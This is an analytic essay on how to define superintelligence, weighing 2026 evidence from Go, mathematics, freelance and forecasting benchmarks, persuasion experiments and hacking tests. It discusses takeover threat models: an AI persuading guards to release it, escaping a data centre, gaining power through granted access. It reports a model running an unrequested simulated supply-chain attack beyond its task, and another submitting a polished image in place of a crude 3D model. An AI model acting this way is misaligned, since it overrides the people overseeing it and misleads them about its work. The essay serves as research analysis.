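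- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The later versions defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56 percent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all but the latest of those attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting.
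- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It had the same weakness.

The defences did help somewhat, since the attacks became harder to train when KataGo searched more. These tests don't settle how a 2026 version would do. Shin didn't need the trick to win in July. Reports of his games describe a memorised opening, a fight in the centre and careful defence of his lead. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, which made superhuman Go easier to achieve, may also cause the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of them would choose.

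A definition based on average performance counts KataGo as superhuman, but one that lets the human study the program first might not. The difference matters for any argument about conflict between people and machines, because high scores on ordinary tasks don't establish that a system would beat an enemy looking for its worst mistake. The attacks on KataGo offer people only limited reassurance, because the attackers had a fixed copy to practise on and could lose as many games as they liked.

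### General models in 2026

All these systems are specialists, but the general-purpose language models of 2026 are strong evidence that general systems can beat people too. If only specialists could, a system superhuman at virtually everything would have to combine a great many of them.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The two scores come from slightly different sets because Epoch corrected or removed faulty problems in June. But even if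 two in five of the original problems had been impossible as written, a model of Astra's ability would have scored far above 5 percent.

Results on FrontierMath show a general model doing work that would require several different specialists, but they don't measure a lead over people, because no human team sat the same test under the same conditions. Genewein and colleagues list other examples from 2026, including a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They add that such results still require a great deal of computing.

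Mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, are also near the top of the table above. This is evidence against the claim that only narrow systems excel, but it is consistent with the explanation that systems surpass humans most easily where feedback is readily available.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September, 62.7 percent with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages what it can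 remember. The Provider Adapter used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

The lower figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the Foundation uses it that way. Which figure suits a definition of superintelligence is less obvious. If a person may bring a notebook, a model should arguably have its best memory system, and the model acts in the world together with its software. But a developer who adapts the harness to a known kind of test may be supplying some of the skill. People already solve every environment, so even a full score would show only that Astra has caught up with them, not that it far exceeds them.

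### Strange intelligence

In March 2026, frontier models could do advanced mathematics but failed almost completely at small games that people can solve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this kind of profile "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of humans. They expect that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, and that it may make absurd mistakes even in the subjects where it excels, because its architecture and training differ from those of people. Two systems that use different methods can reach similar results in most cases, but they will make different mistakes in the cases where those methods give different results.

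They warn that a bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general ability, just as optical illusions don't show that humans are stupid. They also warn that a brilliant result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has the other abilities that usually go with that result in people. Both warnings apply to KataGo. It is still skilled at Go despite its blunder with the ring, but people couldn't have predicted that blunder from its skill.

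The comparison with illusions is a little generous to KataGo. People know about many illusions and can check what they see with a ruler, but KataGo kept losing in much the same way after training on examples of the attack. Whether or not this blind spot counts against KataGo's intelligence, it is a practical weakness because an opponent can trigger it at will.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think people will probably keep an advantage in some areas as long as machines are built differently from us. That difference is a reason to expect uneven ability, but a machine can have uneven ability and still beat humans on every task. System B did so, with leads ranging from 5 to 40 points. The claim that people will keep an advantage is a forecast, and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months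 suggests that a particular weakness may not last.

### Growth and power

AlphaZero is an example of a machine improving itself. It learned from games it played against itself, so as it got better, it had better games to learn from. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, and DeepMind's published curves flatten after the early gains. This process improved its chess but not its learning method, network design or supply of computers, all of which people provided. Self-improvement limited in this way can be very fast and still come to an end.

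Comparison with humans would be a poor way to detect continuing growth. If Stockfish were already 750 Elo points ahead of the human champion and gained another 44, the champion's expected score would fall only from 1.3 percent to 1.0 percent, yet the new version would score about 56 percent against the old one. Similarly, if two systems both "far exceeded" humans at every task on a list, comparing them with humans would barely distinguish one that had stopped improving from one that was still improving quickly. A task-based definition therefore needs separate evidence about growth, such as repeated comparisons between successive systems and an account of who or what is producing the gains.

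Power is easier to judge, at least for the game programs. IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat Kasparov. KataGo can place stones only on a board that someone gives it, and in July the organisers set its computing time and stopped it from computing during Shin's turns. Go programs have changed how professionals train, but the professionals chose to learn from them. The programs' limited power did not come from a lack of skill at the task. People had connected them to very little, and nothing in the games rewarded them for obtaining more. A general model with access to a company's computers is connected to much more, so the harmless record of Go programs is only weak evidence that such a model will be harmless.

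## Economically valuable tasks and whole jobs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition like this counts only work that people pay for, so wages determine which skills matter. A machine can't qualify by winning games such as Go, because few employers need a Go champion.

"Most" could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid. A system that surpassed people only in low-paid office jobs might meet the definition by hours worked but not by wages paid. The word "autonomous" excludes even a system that writes excellent drafts if an expert must approve them.

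A superhuman version of the charter's definition would have to replace "most" with "virtually all", name the best experts or teams as the baseline, and add a margin by which the system must outperform them. The AI Futures Project's definition, which refers to 95 percent of US remote jobs, already does much of this. Because it covers only remote jobs, it also avoids the need for excellent robots, which the charter's wording would create under "virtually all" by including work such as plumbing and nursing.

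The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a cruder test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check this, but profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as ability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising. Even with a threshold of a trillion dollars, a system that could do every job on earth would fail the test if its developer gave it away, or if rivals sold the same thing for little more than the price of electricity.

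OpenAI seems to rely less on the term now. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year are increasingly about the present.

### Why the set of valuable tasks moves

Suppose that clients spend $100 on drafting and $100 on negotiating, and that an AI is better than people at drafting only. It outperforms humans at half of the economically valuable work. Competition then pushes the price of the same drafts down to $5. Drafting now makes up $5 of the $105 clients spend, so the AI outperforms humans at about 5 percent of the valuable work, although its abilities haven't changed. If clients respond to the lower price by ordering ten times as many drafts, drafting's share rises to a third. A developer could therefore meet the charter's definition on the day it releases a system and stop meeting it a year later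 because widespread use of the system lowered the price of the work it does.

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the tasks and their prices at a given date. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did so with 240 freelance projects for which they knew what the professional had charged. They track the falling cost of this fixed bundle with a measure they call "autoflation":

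autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If one project costs $600 and another $200, and an AI can complete only the second, for $20, the total cost falls from $800 to $620, an autoflation of 22.5 percent. Autoflation weights each project by its original price, however cheap the AI's work becomes. But the bundle of projects is fixed, so after some years it may consist largely of work that nobody orders any more.

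Freelance markets already show some of this movement. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article that collects figures from several platforms, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose 90 percent in a year while the average revenue per contract fell 13 percent. Total revenue from these contracts must have risen by about 65 percent, so demand more than made up for the lower price. Entry-level projects fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, against 19.1 percent for the whole market. These figures are second-hand, and AI may not be the only cause of the decline. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in this finding, but it is what one would expect if cheap tasks became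 parts of bigger ones.

Mazeika and colleagues think that a sufficiently general AI could keep up with changes in the work people do. The people who did sums for a living retrained when electronic calculators replaced them, taking up work that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work, and that its developers hadn't merely fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This is a good answer for a system that passes nearly everything, but not for one that passes a sixth of the projects, because a few well-developed skills could account for its successes.

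### Work products and freelance projects

The most widely quoted economic test is OpenAI's own. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP, and picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment maker. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without labels to tell them which was which. (The disguise was imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

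The Remote Labor Index uses real commissions. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects, along with the clients' briefs and files, from freelancers who had already completed them. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | reports, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, audio, design |
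| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best model at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Highest score found | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The newer GDPval figures come from OpenAI, and the newer index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In both tests, a tie with the professional counts as a success.

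GPT-5.5 thus matches or beats professionals on most of one set of paid tasks and hardly any of the other. The kind of work seems to explain this difference better than the length of the tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the index did not fall as the human completion time rose. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the index favours projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, and models are generally weaker at these than at text.

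They also suspected that the first tests had understated what models could do, because agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Those limits explain less of the gap now, because agents in the latest round had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

Even GDPval's 84.9 percent falls well short of "far exceeds". The score comes from comparing the model's work with that of one experienced professional, not the best in the field or a team. If every success were an outright win, the score would correspond to a lead of about 300 Elo points, compared with 750 in the chess example. Any ties make the lead smaller. The scale may be unfair to a very good model, because two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so some of the model's losses may reflect a grader's taste.

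The index also shows why it matters whether "most" refers to tasks or money. The best agent at launch completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, because it succeeded at cheaper projects. Running costs matter too, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost its client $200.

Checking the work is itself a substantial task. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which an evaluator could see only by opening the file.

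### From tasks to a job

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. Each test gives the system a single, complete request, whereas an employee has to find out what the client wants, which files matter and what the company's policies allow. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed some of the context from GDPval's instructions. Neither test includes work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

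Radiology shows the risk of predicting a job's future from its tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan notes that forecasters now project decades of growth in the profession. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and doesn't attribute the projected growth to any known ability in which radiologists outperform AI.

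A worker also has to get through many tasks in a row. If each step of a job succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the result, a chain of 20 steps succeeds with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

To finish the chain 95 percent of the time, the worker would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, who manage long jobs partly because they notice and correct their many mistakes. If a worker corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective reliability per step rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, and the chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

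Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. If every turn carried a 5 percent risk of irreparable failure, a model taking 60 turns would succeed about one time in twenty, which would make scores like GPT-5.5's impossible. At least on tidy tasks, current models' individual turns must therefore be far more reliable than 95 percent, or their later turns must often repair mistakes in earlier ones.

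### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures performance on longer work with a suite of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR 2026). It ranks tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. Both refer to human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people 12 hours.

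The required reliability makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and that its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. (Real curves may be steeper or flatter.)

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

An employer who can easily check the result and try again may care about the first row. The last row is closer to what matters for a payroll system or a surgical robot.

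METR's January 2026 table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of a little over five hours, before a correction that lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 percent horizon was doubling about every four months.

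In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that the result depended heavily on which runs it flagged and how it treated them. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve that report before publication. METR's time horizons are therefore good evidence of rapid progress in software, but poor evidence about the exact level of the newest models. They also don't carry over to work in general, since success on the Remote Labor Index was not related to task length in the way the method requires.

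### Effects on output

One would expect task superiority to increase output first in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads showed no corresponding rise.

Both numbers could be true of an AI that really does make coding much faster. Suppose that writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to

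0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so a team can produce about 30 percent more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would increase releases by only 56 percent. The 36 percent is invented to fit, and extra activity may include a good deal of useless code, but the calculation shows how a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain in the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute this to slow diffusion. They expect effects to lag behind capability because companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of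 work hours. They compare this with the electrification of factories, which paid off only after owners had reorganised production.

The other explanation is that the task tests were too easy. Each task comes with a clear request and omits the parts of a job that the system can't do, so a high score overstates what an employer would get. GPT-5.5's score of 6.3 percent on freelance projects supports this. A company has good reason to keep its designers if the system fails 94 percent of design commissions, so keeping them doesn't show that the company is slow to adapt.

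The easy-test explanation seems clearly better for multimedia work. The choice is harder in software, because programmers evidently did adopt the tools, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If organisations are the obstacle, software releases should keep rising for years as teams reorganise around the models, even if the models stop improving. If the models are the obstacle, a model that can also design, test and decide what to build should raise releases quickly, even in teams that change little else.

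### Paid work and dangerous work

Meeting an economic definition of superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be dangerous. Such a definition measures what employers buy, and much of what makes an AI system frightening, such as the ability to escape from a data centre or organise a coup, has no price on an ordinary labour market. A system could fail most of the Remote Labor Index because it draws badly and can't transcribe music, and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers. Another could do the accounts of every company in the country and have no unusual ability to harm anyone.

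An AI's ability to do economically valuable work would be relevant evidence of whether it could gain power. Some paid work, such as software engineering and security testing, uses skills that are useful to an attacker. AI research is also paid work, and a system that could do it might help improve itself. Economic value also gives people a reason to provide access. A company that finds an AI better and cheaper than its finance department will be tempted to give it access to the company's accounts, and competitors may feel obliged to follow. The system may then gain power through many ordinary business decisions, without having to seize it.

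That is a possible linking premise, but the definition doesn't contain it. Someone who relies on it has to show that employers would grant the access, that they couldn't easily revoke it, and that the system would use it against them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure any of these. A company can also buy the work while withholding the access, for instance by letting the AI prepare payments that only a human can release, though each check reduces the speed that made the AI attractive.

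## Strategically relevant tasks: forecasting, persuasion and hacking

A definition of superintelligence could instead list the tasks that give a system influence over people, computers and resources, whether or not anyone pays for them. Bostrom gives such a list in *Superintelligence*. He thinks we can learn little about what a machine could do from general scales, and says we would have no idea what to expect from a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. So he names six tasks that would matter strategically to a system pursuing its own goals. A system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

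| Superpower | Skills | What the system could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and programming | more ability at everything else |
| Strategising | planning, forecasting, setting priorities | distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | understanding and persuading people | human helpers, or release by its guards |
| Hacking | finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
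| Technology research | designing advanced technologies | weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | paid intellectual work | money for hardware, services and influence |

Bostrom selects these tasks for their effects, since each yields something useful for almost any goal. One superpower can partly make up for lacking another. For example, a system that can't hack but earns a lot of money could hire hackers.

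A definition based on this list would exclude KataGo, but it wouldn't disqualify a system for failing to transcribe music. Critics would also find it harder to accuse defenders of picking convenient tasks, since the argument for catastrophe depends on these ones. But Bostrom doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and an evaluator would still have to choose the human opponents. The list also describes capability, so it leaves open whether having all six superpowers would make a system dominant.

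### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known prediction, from their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no amount of skill can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

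Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the party ahead in the polls wins 70 percent of a certain kind of election. Someone who always answers "70 percent" has an average squared error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Nobody can do better with the same information, however fast they calculate. More generally, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected error is

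*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

If an event has a true chance *p*, the expected squared error of a forecast *f* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is irreducible, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent. People who answer "60 percent" have an expected error of 0.22, and even a perfect AI would reduce that by less than 5 percent. If they answered "30 percent", their expected error would be 0.37, and the AI could easily beat them. The prediction therefore holds only if the irreducible error is large and people are already close to it. It's hard to check how close they are, because nobody can observe the true chance of a single election.

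Writing for the AI Futures Project, Alexander uses the history of forecasting to support his objection that nothing fixes the limit at the human level. In 1980, people might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying the subject around 1985, then found a small group of "superforecasters" who did, and later methods of combining forecasts let crowds outperform individuals. Alexander makes a similar argument about persuasion, saying that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted how persuasive Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be.

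Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better data and tools help both sides, and the election example also illustrates this. A new kind of poll might divide the elections into two equal groups, where the leading party wins 90 percent of one and 50 percent of the other. The irreducible error then falls to an average of 0.17 for everyone who uses the poll.

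This answer works if people can use the new information as well as AI can, but they may not be able to when public information takes too long to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. A human team could do either, but probably not for every question it faces. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his or her research in half an hour. Whether people stay near the limit may therefore depend on how much reading their tools can do for them.

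### Forecasting contests in 2026

From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran one of the closest tests of the prediction. Ten professional forecasters and ten leading bots (AI systems that enter forecasts automatically) competed on the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It combined the ten forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

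The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. It had been 20 points behind in the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's scores are logarithmic. If the professionals give the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of 70 percent, a 20-point gap means the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a 1.25-point gap means they gave it about 69 percent.

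Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an even smaller gap for the following contest, 0.26 points in the professionals' favour, which is well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

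These contests don't refute the prediction about forecasting. The opponents were trained humans, and the spring interval makes a large AI lead unlikely on questions of that kind. The contests are an imperfect test of the prediction, though, because Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts statistically, which may differ from letting them work as a team, and many questions had nothing to do with geopolitics. A typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

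The contests give less support to the reason behind the prediction, which is that trained people are already near the irreducible error. Bots should catch up with trained people and then stop if this is true, but continue improving if the irreducible error is much lower. Either way, the two would tie in the year the bots caught up. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case for this question. He admits that he has thought about this prediction longer than any other by Narayanan and Kapoor without finding a decisive refutation, and he expects a decisive answer within two years.

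Other comparisons use different human baselines. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that language models had passed the median member of the public by October 2025, though GPT-4.5's error of 0.101 was still higher than the superforecasters' 0.081. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

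On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 percent. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

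The Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction than its result suggests. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and they competed as individuals. The scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can revise every forecast whenever news arrives. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The result counts against a claim that AI can't beat skilled individuals at forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise teams with tools.

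AI has a much clearer lead in speed and cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks such profits come partly from automation, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week. Doing so doesn't require better judgement on any single question. Whether the profits come from automation or better judgement hardly matters for Bostrom's purposes, since the money buys the same things.

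Strategising also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took a particular action. These contests mostly leave them out. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AIs still trailed top superforecasters.

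Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the economy usually does badly after the opposition wins an election. The opposition may have harmed the economy, or voters may have chosen the opposition because the economy was already doing badly. Keeping the opposition out of office would help only in the first case. The Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a real country, so good evidence about AI's skill at planning will be harder to get than scores on election forecasts. Good evidence about its skill at forecasting decades ahead will also be harder to get.

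### Persuasion by text

The evidence on persuasion is more favourable to AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes.

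| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI's effect was about one and a half times as large. Those who returned for the second experiment spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results didn't improve significantly.

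The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second each, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

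This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few tasks outside games. Discussing a policy doesn't seem to require rapid calculation, yet limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its lead. The results also count against the idea that trained people are near the limit of what anyone can achieve in a text conversation.

They don't contradict the prediction, though, because participants lose nothing by changing an opinion on a questionnaire. The human persuaders also lacked some simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs, or a team that divided up the writing, might close some of the gap.

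### Donations and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the difference was less than 15 pence per person.

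This experiment goes further than the others because it measured an action with a real cost. But the action wasn't clearly against anyone's interest. A donor who cares about children may consider the pound well spent, and many people give to charity without an expert persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection in a 2025 essay about an older test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argue that the test reveals little about whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. So it would be unfair to accuse them of changing their prediction after seeing the new result.

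These experiments therefore leave the part about self-interest untested, but the argument for it has weakened. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to be near the limit of persuasion, and in text conversations about policy humans were not. A defender of the prediction could reply that requests that go against people's interests are different. Someone asked to hand over their savings may refuse because they understand their interests, and in that case more facts won't help. A better test would give people a strong reason to refuse, perhaps by paying them to keep a secret that the persuader tries to extract, and would compare AI with people experienced at extracting secrets.

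Hackenburg and colleagues followed up in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy. Among participants who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

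A political campaign would have to repeat its conversations or time them carefully to overcome this decay. The decay would matter less to an AI trying to persuade a guard to release it, because the AI would need to succeed only once. But unlike a participant in a paid survey, the guard would know that the AI was trying to get out and would have good reasons to refuse.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a later result. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release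 version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task.

These results show that AI is considerably skilled at hacking and improving quickly. But they compare models with a fixed goal or with each other, so they don't establish a lead over the best human hackers. An intelligence agency with months to prepare would be particularly hard to beat, and it would face defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

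### Which humans AI has beaten

| Task | AI is ahead of | AI is not shown to be ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events a few months away | the median member of the public; the human entrants in one Metaculus Cup | a team of ten professionals, which is about level |
| Changing opinions by text | elite debaters and professional canvassers, as individuals | human teams, or people with prepared text |
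| Obtaining small donations by text | professional canvassers, as individuals | canvassers working face to face |
| Persuading people against their own interest | nobody, for lack of a suitable test | trained humans |
| Hacking simulated networks | earlier models | expert human teams |

By late 2026, the clearest case of superiority over human experts in these tests was persuasion by text, measured by how much strangers changed their answers to a questionnaire. The AI's lead over the debaters was less than 5 points out of 100 and depended on writing more and faster, so "far exceeds" would be a generous description. These results could support the claim that a superintelligent system already exists if the definition requires only a lead over individual experts at one strategic task, but not if it requires a large lead over the best human teams at all six of Bostrom's tasks.

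## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, from chapter 3 of his 2014 book, describe how a mind could surpass human minds without listing any tasks. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
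- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of the chapter, compares a mind to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The group's organiser thought that joining minds was mainly a way to become faster or better, so collective superintelligence may describe how a system is built more than how it excels.

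Each form suits different tasks, which Bostrom calls its "direct reach". He thinks all three have the same "indirect reach", because each could in time produce the others.

### Speed and waiting

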